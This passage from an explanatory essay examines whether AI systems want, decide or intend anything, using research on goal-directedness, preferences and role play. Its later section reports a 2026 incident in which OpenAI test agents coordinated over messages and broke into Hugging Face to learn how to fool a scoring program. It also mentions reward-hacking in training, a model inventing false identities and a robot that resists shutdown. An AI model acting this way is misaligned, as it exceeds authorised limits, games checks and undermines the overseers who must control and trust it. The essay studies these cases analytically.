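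chance of cheese if it goes right = (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

chance of cheese if it goes left = (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.30

So a mouse that wants cheese should go right. Now suppose the experimenter changes the odds.

| | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually on the right (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese usually on the left (p = 0.75, q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
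| Cheese usually on the right, but the mouse usually slips (p = 0.25, q = 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The mouse passes if it switches sides after either change. In the bottom row, switching sides means setting off away from the cheese to slide towards it. A mouse with a fixed habit of running at cheese would never do this.

The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, in secret, even an ideal mouse will go to the wrong side. So the experimenter must keep the new odds in place for many trials and see what the mouse settles on. People are easier to test, because the experimenter can tell them about the change.

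The method can also separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

To test whether the thermostat is an agent, suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. When the room is cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on and leaves it on as the room gets colder. It never adapts, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. So the thermostat together with the process that designed it does pass the test. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

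Defenders of the tool view may like this result because people did the adapting, but adaptation can also happen without people. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that bacteria swim towards some chemicals that they can hardly use as food. A single bacterium doesn't seem to learn that its swimming is no longer useful. Over many generations, though, bacteria that waste energy this way may leave fewer descendants, and the habit may die out. On this test, the bacterium looks rather like the thermostat, with natural selection in place of the engineers. Since natural selection has no desires, some readers will conclude that the test detects adaptation, which is only part of agency.

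The same reasoning applies to AI systems that learn by reward. Engineers usually freeze a system's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, after training. Suppose they train a program to walk through a maze and then swap its left and right controls. The frozen program keeps pressing the old buttons and hits the wall, whereas further training would have corrected it. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained program.

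That doesn't settle the matter for language models, because a model with frozen weights can still respond to new information. Suppose a cinema's website has mixed up its buttons, so that "Cancel" buys the ticket, and Nora tells her AI agent about it. If the agent then clicks "Cancel" to buy a ticket, it has adjusted to a change in what its action does, even though its weights haven't changed. So frozen weights alone don't show whether a system would pass, which depends on how well it responds to information about changes it didn't encounter in training.

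The accounts so far put the line in different places:

| Account | Simplest of the six cases that passes | What the simpler cases lack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard view | Nora, or the mouse if it forms intentions | They do nothing intentionally |
| Frankfurt | The spider, in his own example | No creature guides the movement |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | The bacterium | They don't maintain themselves |
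| Dennett | The thermostat, barely | Talk of beliefs and desires adds nothing to the prediction |
| Kenton and colleagues | The mouse, or any simpler animal that can learn | They wouldn't adapt on their own if their actions had different effects |

### Putting a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a measurement in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They calculate how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

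Their mouse is on dry ground. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the mouse can see which, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To work out what a cheese-seeking mouse would do, they imagine one that wants cheese but is otherwise as random as possible. They can adjust how competent this imaginary mouse is, from one that moves at random to one that never misses. Then they pick the setting that best predicts the real mouse, which here is the one that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The score is:

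score = average of log(probability predicted from the goal) − average of log(probability of a random guess)

For this mouse, using natural logarithms:

score = (0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the most that anything can score on a single choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. With more choices, the scores add up:

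score = highest average of Σ [log(probability predicted from the goal) − log(1 / number of options)]

The sum Σ runs over all the choices, and "highest" means at the competence setting that makes the sum largest. A mouse that makes the right turn at ten junctions can therefore score 6.9. Its score is ten times higher because it has given ten times as much evidence of wanting the cheese, not because it wants the cheese ten times as much. At a single junction, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its failure to get any is no accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such scores could be given a minus sign.

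The rock scores zero because it has only one option and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The thermostat scores very well if it always turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one, because the goal of keeping the room at 65 degrees then predicts every switch. So a system can get full marks on this measure and still fail the test of Kenton and colleagues. The measure shows how well a goal fits what a system does under present conditions, while the test depends on what it would do under different ones. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that tests of the second kind may help separate a system's true goals from ones that happen to fit.

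The score also depends heavily on which goals the researchers consider. Any program that always gives the same output for the same input perfectly fits the goal of producing those outputs. For this reason, the researchers say that measuring a language model against the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. Measuring Nora's ticket agent against something in the world, such as whether she gets a ticket, would be more useful.

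### Burning down the garage

Even if we can predict a system's behaviour from a result, the system may not have acted to get that result. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Every time Bob burns a garage next to a car, he destroys the car too, but that isn't why he burns the garage.

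They define an agent as intending an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to produce that outcome. Suppose Bob values the insurance money at 10 and the garage at 4, so the fire gains him 6 and doing nothing gains him 0.

- If he were going to get the money anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10. That is at least as good as 6, so he intends to get the money.
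- If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0. That is worse than 6, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

Their formal definition says the same with expected utility, the average value to the agent of what may happen:

expected utility of what it did ≤ expected utility of an alternative, with the outcome fixed as its own action would have made it

Sometimes several outcomes have to be fixed together. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and no one of these would be enough alone. The definition then applies to the smallest set of outcomes that, if fixed, would make keeping the money just as good. That set contains all three of her reasons, but not the newsletter the charity will send her.

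It also counts the means to a goal as intended. A robot that has to fetch coffee must get the beans, work the machine and stay on until it finishes. If something else guaranteed that it would stay on, it wouldn't need to resist anyone who reached for the switch. So when it resists, it intends to stay on, even if it cares only about coffee.

An agent's beliefs matter as well. In an old example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him in that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

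A machine's beliefs are hard to read, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that uses only behaviour. If a system acts differently once an outcome is guaranteed, it had intended that outcome. They apply this test to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so it hadn't been running to get the coin, although that is what its trainers wanted. Another program, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped running to the end once it had a coin in front of it, so it had intended to get one.

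This captures what it is to do something for a reason, but Ward and colleagues set aside intentions for the future, such as Nora's at noon. Their definition also assumes that outcomes can be good or bad "for the agent". Anyone who thinks a machine's goals belong to its designers will say that the coffee robot's success is good only for the person who wanted coffee. The behavioural version avoids this problem by not mentioning what is good for the system, but it applies to almost anything that adapts. Ward and colleagues accept this, and say that the better we can model a system as a rational agent, the more appropriate it is to talk of intent. That brings back Dennett's question of how useful such a model has to be.

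### The cheese-craving stone

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They replace the mouse with a stone. Because the stone can't move, its behavior is both the best it can do to get the cheese and what it would do at random. They ask whether we should say that the stone craves cheese. In another example, they replace the cheese with a black hole, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes.

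They concede that MacDermott and colleagues may already have dealt with the stone, by proving that nothing can score above 0 for a goal it can't affect. The proof seems to cover the black hole too. If every choice has the same result, the goal predicts no better than a random guess, and the score is 0. But these cases do show that a system may have a goal it has no way to reveal. If somebody tied Nora to a chair, she would still want tea but would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence for a goal isn't evidence that there is no goal.

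Rajcic and Søgaard have a better objection about how finely to state a goal. The mouse may want cheese, mozzarella, or one brand of mozzarella. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later, or it may only be looking for something yellow. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within an hour. Each added detail makes a different goal, and everything the mouse has done so far may fit many of them, much as all the sums a person has done may fit both addition and quaddition.

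An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the problem. A program had to reach a goal square on a small grid without falling off a cliff, and the researchers made the task easier by adding more goal squares. The best policies headed for the nearest ones. As the task got easier, these policies scored lower for pursuing the goal the researchers had set, because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. But they still scored highly for pursuing a narrower goal that nobody had set, which was to reach only the nearest squares.

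Experiments can rule out some of the possibilities, for example by offering the mouse cheddar, dyeing the cheese blue, or feeding the mouse beforehand. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there will always be further details to test, but the same is true of people. Nora may want tea without having decided whether any hot drink would do, in which case there may be no exact answer to what she wants. A vague goal is still a goal, just as a hill is real even though nobody can say exactly where it ends.

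Another approach is to look for the goal inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this to show that networks don't store their goals in a readable form. This is weak evidence, because the networks only sorted points into groups and weren't pursuing anything. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that a different kind of program might have succeeded. They think the existing measures have some use, but that a score describes how well a system fits somebody's model of it.

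### Does it depend on how you look?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this worry from goals to agency as a whole. They work mostly at Google DeepMind, and they argue that nobody can say whether something is an agent without first choosing a frame of reference. They start from the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, divide the one about norms into having a goal and adapting to reach it, and argue that each of the resulting four depends on a choice:

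- Where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which one can count as part of the person or as part of the world.
- Whether it is the source of what it does. The test of Kenton and colleagues gives different answers depending on which variables one includes.
- Whether it has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
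- Whether it adapts. A program that responds differently to different inputs seems to adapt, but one can also describe it as following a single fixed rule that covers all the inputs.

The choice of what counts as adapting matters for language models. When Nora's AI agent clicks "Cancel" because she told it about the buttons, one person will say that it changed its policy, and another will say that its policy always included acting on what it reads about buttons.

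Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. For example, some learning programs have one part that picks actions and another that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Their method finds two agents in such a program if it is described in detail, but only one if it is described more coarsely. They also report that the method wrongly treats a robot and the person it is helping as a single agent when the two have exactly the same goal.

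Some of these choices are plainly better than others, although Abel and colleagues call them arbitrary. We can predict from the mouse's wish for cheese that it will change sides when the odds change, but we can't predict anything about a rock from its supposed wish to convince people. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one could choose between frames by how much they help to predict or explain, as Dennett would.

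Their argument about boundaries also leaves out the reason for the condition they borrowed. They ask where an observer should draw a system's boundary, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues wanted systems that draw their own. A bacterium, for example, maintains its membrane whether or not anyone observes it. But even when a system makes its own boundary, an observer can still have a choice about where to place it. A spider builds its web and feels its prey through the threads, so one could say that the spider ends at its feet or at the edge of the web.

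Even if agency depends on a frame, it can still be real. A passenger asleep on a train is motionless relative to her seat and moving at a hundred miles an hour relative to the fields. Her speed is a fact once we specify what we are measuring it against. Similarly, once the experimenter has chosen the ice, the cheese and the two directions, whether the mouse changes sides is a fact about the mouse. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues say they don't yet have an exact definition of a frame or a formal proof of their claim.

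Some ingredients of agency come in degrees. A mouse that adjusts to the cheese, the ice and a new maze adapts to more changes than one that adjusts only to the cheese. But there is no single scale of agency, because different accounts measure different things, and a system can have a lot of one and none of another. For example, a chess program picks among dozens of moves but has nothing to keep alive, while a bacterium has a body to keep alive but can do little more than swim or tumble.

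We may not be able to say whether Nora's ticket agent is an agent until we know why someone is asking. If she wants to know whether it will find a way around her spending limit, she can test what it does when its usual method stops working. She can't use that test to find out whether it cares about the ticket.

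## Do today's AI systems want or decide anything?

When Nora's AI agent finds her a cinema ticket, she would need different evidence to tell whether it decided which website to use, whether it wanted the ticket, and whether it intended to buy one.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding: selecting among options by evaluating them | Its choice changes when the results of the options change | It does the same thing whatever the options lead to |
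| Wanting: a stable state that guides behaviour across settings | The same aim shows up in many tasks, and the system gives up other things for it | The aim disappears when the task changes |
| Intending: holding to a plan | It settles on something, works out the steps and keeps going despite distractions | It starts afresh at every step |

People don't meet these standards perfectly. Nora may decide on Monday to save money, then buy a coat on Tuesday. But if she chose tea over coffee only when somebody asked her in French, we would doubt that she preferred tea.

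None of this evidence is about consciousness. On theories like Strawson's, a system that met all three standards without being conscious would still want nothing, but knowing its aim would help us predict its behavior.

### A maze with a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goals in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. They gave it a map of a maze, drawn in text characters, and told it to reach a goal square by moving up, down, left or right, one step at a time. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares wide, and ranged from open floors to mazes with so many walls that no route looped back on itself. The researchers used a standard route-finding program to work out the best moves, and compared each of the model's moves with them.

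On open floors, all of the model's moves were among the best available, compared with about two thirds in the mazes with the most walls. Rotating or mirroring the mazes, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. A system with a fixed habit, such as heading for the top right-hand corner, would have done worse in some of these versions. So the model's moves depended on where the goal was, which is good evidence that it decides in the undemanding sense.

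The researchers then examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. They trained probes, which are small separate networks, to guess from those numbers what was on each square of the maze. If a probe guesses well, the activations must contain information about the maze. The best probe was right about 70% of the time. It was poor at finding walls, but its guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were within two squares of the correct ones on average, even in the largest mazes. The model seems to have something like a rough map of the maze that includes the goal.

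The probe's reconstruction of the maze may explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the model's bad moves would have been good ones in the reconstructed maze. A driver with an out-of-date map makes similar mistakes while still trying to get home. But some of these matches must be luck, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstruction. Arghal and colleagues think this is because the probe had to pick a single square for the goal, while the model's own representation was spread across several.

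Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out any reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. A probe could beat random guessing just by learning that moves tend to repeat, so that comparison is not quite fair. Still, the model appears to have a vague plan before it starts to reason, and reasoning makes the next few moves clearer and the later ones less so.

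Finding a plan in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers replaced some activations with ones from a maze where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. They say they have not yet shown that what the probes found causes what the model does.

Other mazes contained a key. In one version a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Then the researchers removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal in 99% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model picked it up in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned in training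 to associate keys with progress in games.

These results suggest that a goal in a prompt can organise what a model does. It can make the model fetch a key it needs, and the model adjusts when somebody moves the goal. But the goal is part of the task and lasts only until the task is over. A user can also replace it by changing two characters on a map, whereas nobody could get rid of Nora's wish for tea so easily.

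The model's tendency to go for the key is like a want in one respect, since it seems to have carried over from training. It could also be a habit, like opening the fridge whenever you walk into the kitchen. One way to find out would be to move the key further and further from the route and see how far the model would go to get it. In 83% of the runs without a door, the model didn't go for the key.

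### Preferences that change with the job

If a model has wants of its own, they should show up when it chooses between things that nobody has told it to pursue. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models many pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and asked which of the two they preferred. Then they looked for a set of scores, or utilities, that would explain the answers. In the kind of statistical model they used, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for some inconsistency:

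chance of choosing A over B = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²) )

Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and 1 becoming 84%. So if A and B have the same average utility, the model picks each of them half the time, and if A's average is higher by the combined spread, it picks A 84% of the time. No set of utilities would fit well if a model often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

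Mazeika and colleagues found that the more capable a model was, the better utilities fitted its answers, and that models from different companies came to resemble one another. The answers also stayed consistent when the researchers translated the questions into seven languages, changed the phrasing or put unrelated text in front. They concluded that value systems emerge in these models without anyone programming them in. They also reported that models valued their own well-being above that of some people.

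Newer models are consistent in this way too. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that, for seven of them, fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. But a system can give consistent answers without wanting anything, as an atlas does when it ranks countries by population. Preferences usually affect behaviour as well, so someone who prefers chocolate to crisps will generally go to more trouble for chocolate. The researchers therefore used the rankings in experiments on the models' behaviour, and found a gap between the rankings and the behaviour.

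*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preferences stay the same when the task changes. The researchers gave five models the same pairs of options, sometimes as a bare question and sometimes as part of a job, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video diary script. The models made more than 1.2 million choices, some between countries (for example, which had the more interesting culture) and others between outcomes like those in Mazeika and colleagues' study.

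Changing the task made much more difference than rewording the question. All five models chose richer countries than their own average when they answered the bare question, and poorer ones when they wrote the video script. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most advanced of the five, was the most changeable, with choices that differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between tasks, compared with 15 for the smallest model.

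The models ranked the broad kinds of outcome in much the same order across tasks, but the order within a kind often changed. The rates at which they would trade one outcome for another also changed, typically by a factor of about 2.5. For example, a model that treated one life in one country as worth two in another might treat it as worth five when given a different task.

So these preferences mostly stay the same when the question is reworded, but their details change when the model is given a different job. The models may want different things in different settings, or many of the choices may never have expressed wants at all. A ghostwriter may put one opinion in a politician's speech and the opposite in a comedian's, and we learn little about her own opinions from either. Asking the question without specifying a job doesn't solve this problem, because answering a survey is also a job.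 According to Trhlik and colleagues, the answers to that plain question weren't even an average of the answers given in the other jobs.

The parts that stay the same are better candidates for wants. They include the broad ranking of outcomes and, at a more general level, the tendency to do whatever job the user has set. A good ghostwriter has that tendency too, and we would readily say that she wants to do the job well.

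### What the chimpanzee didn't say

Some researchers report that AI systems scheme, meaning they secretly pursue goals their developers don't share. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare these reports with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The best-known subject was a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned to make over a hundred signs. Herbert Terrace, who ran the project, at first thought Nim was combining signs into sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he found Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

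Summerfield and colleagues think the ape researchers read human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and had no clear theory of what would count as language. They think research on scheming risks repeating these three mistakes. The first is easy to make. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic experiment in which people watched a film of moving triangles and circles and saw a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. The mistake is probably even easier to make with a language model, because it also writes sentences about what it is trying to do.

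This is a reason to be careful with cases like that of Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that invented false identities during a security test. A single episode can show that a system is capable of something, but not how often it would do it or whether it would have done the same with slightly different instructions. Finding that out requires controlled comparisons, like the one Arghal and colleagues made when they removed the door. There may still be something to find, just as later research found that apes communicate in many ways, though not in sentences.

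### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest episode so far took place in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

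OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that most of the activity came from one research model running with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, some of which had accidentally been made impossible. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two members of the AI-testing organisation METR and one of Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

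They had soon worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise, so the answers weren't their main target. From a paper about the test, they had concluded that the scoring program would check how they had got the flag. Many of them attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how that program worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version didn't make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

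(Words such as "hope" and "concluded" come naturally here, and both reports use words like them. Whether they are literally true is the question.)

METR looked at the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined. Most gave several:

- 97 mentioned information about the scoring program, or access to it.
- 89 mentioned solutions, or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 mentioned getting passwords or equipment that the group could share.
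- 21 mentioned helping other agents.

These figures are rough because other AI systems did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what caused its action, much as people sometimes give sincere but mistaken explanations of what they do.

On one reading, the agents' only goal was to pass the test, and everything else they did was a means to that. A reader who commented on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), an essay by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, took roughly this view, suggesting that "the system is trying very hard to complete the task". Two findings support this reading. 97 agents mentioned the scoring program, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

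But OpenAI had asked the agents to use a particular weakness in a particular program, and many noted in their reasoning that attacking another company went beyond that. So a goal of passing by any means can't have come from the instructions alone. It more likely came from training, which rewards a model for good scores. OpenAI found that, during one of the training runs behind this model, complicated forms of cheating became more common and earned rewards. The company had therefore strengthened a tendency it didn't want, much as the programmer who mistyped the queen's value gave the chess program a goal nobody had chosen.

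A second reading is that some agents formed new goals while working. Cotra was surprised by how often they helped each other when doing so didn't help with their own exercises. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own run but might produce useful information for the others. One agent observed that the group had drifted from its original task. Another hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". No person had told these agents to serve the group, and they seem to have picked up that aim from one another.

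OpenAI's less dramatic explanation is that the agents were carrying over habits from training in which they had worked in teams. This is compatible with the second reading, since a general habit of loyalty may come from training even if the loyalty to this particular group is new. But only 21 of the 100 agents mentioned helping others as a reason for joining, and most of those who helped could also expect the group's discoveries to be useful to them. The goal of passing therefore explains more for most of the agents.

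The third reading is that the agents had no goal. A language model continues text, and when its context is full of messages from other agents excited about hacking, the most likely continuation is more hacking. METR's report gives this reading some support, because many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and seemed to join in the general hope of finding something interesting. The setting also mattered. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to break into the company's infrastructure during such tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The agents were copies of one model, yet while most of those on the message board joined the attack, a few called it unethical and refused.

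This reading can't easily explain why so many different actions served the same end. The agents changed their methods when one failed, divided up the work and set up a new message board after OpenAI had wiped the old one. Each step was a continuation of some text, but that doesn't explain the pattern, just as Nora's muscles don't explain why she tries a second shop when the first has no milk. In the undemanding sense, the agents had a goal. Someone who thinks real goals require feelings or a living body can accept all of this and still say the agents wanted nothing.

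Researchers could help separate the first two readings by repeating the test in a sealed copy of the original environment and convincing the agents that the flag alone would earn them a pass. Agents that were only trying to pass should hand in the flag and stop. Any that stayed to help the others would have some further aim.

The incident also gives the best evidence so far about intention. One agent agreed to try something that might wreck its own exercise, said on the message board that it would report the result, and went ahead. Its record ends there, and it never reported the result. This has the main features of Nora's plan at noon to have tea at four, since the agent settled on something in advance, others relied on it, and it carried out the plan to its own detriment. However, the commitment lasted for only part of a single run and depended on notes and messages rather than on any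 lasting change in the model.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring an AI system from 0 to 4 on each of five signs that courts and philosophers use to recognise intent, then averaging the scores. The signs are having a stable purpose, foreseeing consequences, acting unprompted, persisting over time, and matching means to ends. Chiappetta and Mahari haven't yet tried the test on real systems. The average can also mislead, because a system with no foresight would still score 3.2, in their second-highest band, if it scored 4 on the other signs. More usefully, they suggest that designers can strengthen or weaken these features, for example by limiting how much a system remembers.

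### Hollow machines, actors and believers

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks people should stop looking for motives in AI systems. In a 2026 essay that Mint republished from Project Syndicate, he writes that AI agents "do not have innate preferences or underlying motivations". He calls them hollow and says they complete sequences and pursue goals that people set. He mainly criticizes Anthropic, which trains its model Claude on a document that raises the possibility that Claude has feelings and interests. He argues that when Claude talks as if it might have them, it is only repeating what Anthropic trained it to say.

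That is a good reason not to treat a model's statements about itself as independent testimony. Suleyman's argument is weaker when he says that studying what models choose will reveal only what training put into them. A preference that came from training may still be a preference, as Nora's love of the piano is. He also moves straight from saying that AI agents aren't conscious to saying that they have no motivations, although the second claim needs its own argument. Later in the essay he says that the agents in the July attack could deceive people and sacrifice themselves. He may only be describing how they behaved, but it is hard to describe that behaviour without mentioning what it was for.

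Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but whose objectives remain grounded in human design and use. They want to acknowledge that such systems can act on their own without implying that the systems have humanlike intentions. The term suits Nora's ticket agent better than the agents in the July attack, whose objective had diverged from what anyone at OpenAI designed or used them to do.

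*Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, offers another view, in which a language model is like an actor. In their account, the model has learned from human writing how all sorts of characters talk, and in each conversation it plays one that suits the text so far. If the character seems to want something, that is part of the role. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot may answer every question without having settled on one. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the chatbot may name a different object each time, always one that fits its earlier replies.

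The chatbot in this game hasn't committed to an object, though it talks as if it had. But this depends on how the system is set up, since a model that can make private notes could write down "teapot" before the first question and keep to it. The role-play view fits the study of preferences well, because a model that changes its values between a school essay and a video diary is behaving rather like an actor changing parts. It fits the July attack less well, because an actor who plays a thief doesn't normally steal anything. If he does, it hardly matters to the victim that he was playing a part. Shanahan and his co-authors themselves warned that role play can do real harm once a model can send emails or spend money.

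The actor comparison also raises the question of who, if anyone, is doing the acting. A human actor wants applause or a wage, and stays the same person from one role to the next. Shanahan and his co-authors don't think there is anyone like that behind a model's characters. Their opponents can reply that we would call someone kind if they had acted kindly for forty years, and that a character a model plays in nearly every conversation, with the same helpful manner and the same refusals, is likewise no longer much like a role.

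The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman come closer to granting such systems minds. They start from interpretationism, a theory related to Dennett's, which says that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. If a belief that Paris is in France and a desire to be helpful best explain what a chatbot does, then on this theory it has that belief and that desire. It doesn't matter whether the chatbot is conscious or whether engineers gave it the desire. The evidence about preferences makes it hard to attribute a detailed list of desires to a model, because the best explanation of its choices in one task may be a poor explanation of its choices in the next. It is less of a problem for attributing a general desire to help, which could lead to different choices in different tasks.

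Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychologist, goes further and argues that some present systems have what he calls functional free will. He relies on List's three conditions: acting towards goals, having alternatives and controlling what one does. His main real example is Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. It proposes tasks for itself, such as making a pickaxe, writes small programs to carry them out, and rewrites them when they fail. Martela argues that we can't understand what Voyager does without supposing that it has goals and chooses between options. He says this doesn't make it conscious.

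Voyager chooses its own tasks, but its designers instructed the language model to discover as many different things in the game as possible. It has roughly the freedom of an explorer whose employer sends her to an unmapped island to look around, and who decides each morning where to go. Even if Voyager decides in the same sense, it doesn't follow that it could come to prefer not to explore.

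## When does a tool control its user?

On one definition of control, a thing that wants nothing can't control anyone. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett wrote that A controls B if A can "drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states" A wants. A training card written for Britain's Ministry of Defence, *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, splits this into two requirements. The controller must have intentions about the thing's state or behaviour and be able to carry them out. Nora controls a toy car if she can make it go forwards, backwards, left or right as she pleases. She needn't be able to make it fly, because flying isn't one of its normal states.

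Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, describe a swimmer whom a rip current carries away from the beach, however hard she swims. She has lost control of where she is going, but the current doesn't control her in Dennett's sense, because there is nowhere it wants her to be. A tool that wants nothing is in the same position as the current. If somebody is controlling the tool's user, it must be the people who made the tool or who run it. (Dennett allowed that a controller might have only something like desires. Since he was willing to take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, this could let in some simple machines.)

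Engineers use the word "control" differently. According to *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024), control depends on a reference, a state that the system is set to reach or avoid. Designers or evolution can supply the reference, and no mental state has to accompany it. A thermostat controls a room's temperature in this way.

A machine can also control something about a person in this way. Suppose Nora's treadmill reads her pulse through a strap, and she sets a target of 140 beats a minute. The treadmill tilts upwards when her heart slows and levels out when it speeds up. It controls her heart rate, although it doesn't want anything. But she chose the target and can step off. If her employer had chosen it and cut her pay whenever she stepped off, the feedback loop would be the same, but her employer would also control her in Dennett's sense.

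In both senses, controlling something is more than causing what happens to it. Dennett (2019) contrasts remote control with ballistic trajectories in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*. Someone who throws a ball causes its flight but can't correct it afterwards. A drone pilot can correct the drone's flight. Dennett points out that she can do this only because she keeps getting feedback on what each push of the joystick has done.

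One can also control a person without taking over her mind. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler reports another of Dennett's points, that one can sometimes control a self-controlling being by arranging the outside factors to which it predictably responds. The being still makes its own decisions. Latour's chancellor used a speed bump to slow drivers down in this way.

### Four ways to relate to a tool

People often say that a tool controls someone when they mean that she can't do without it. The map on Nora's phone can illustrate four relations that are easy to confuse:

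- **Using.** Nora wants to visit a friend, looks up the street and walks there.
- **Depending.** After years of following the map, she can't find her way across town without it.
- **Being steered.** The map's makers take money from a chain of coffee shops and list routes past its branches first. Nora usually takes the first route, although she could easily pick another.
- **Being controlled.** Nora gets a job delivering parcels. The map sets her route, tracks her van and warns her whenever she leaves the route. After three warnings she loses the job.

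Each relation can occur without the others. A patient on dialysis would die without the machine, but the machine doesn't steer her life towards anything. A tourist who uses a map for only one day can let it steer him past a dozen coffee shops. But dependence makes control easier. If the owner of the dialysis machine threatened to turn it off unless the patient signed over her house, her dependence would give him power over her.

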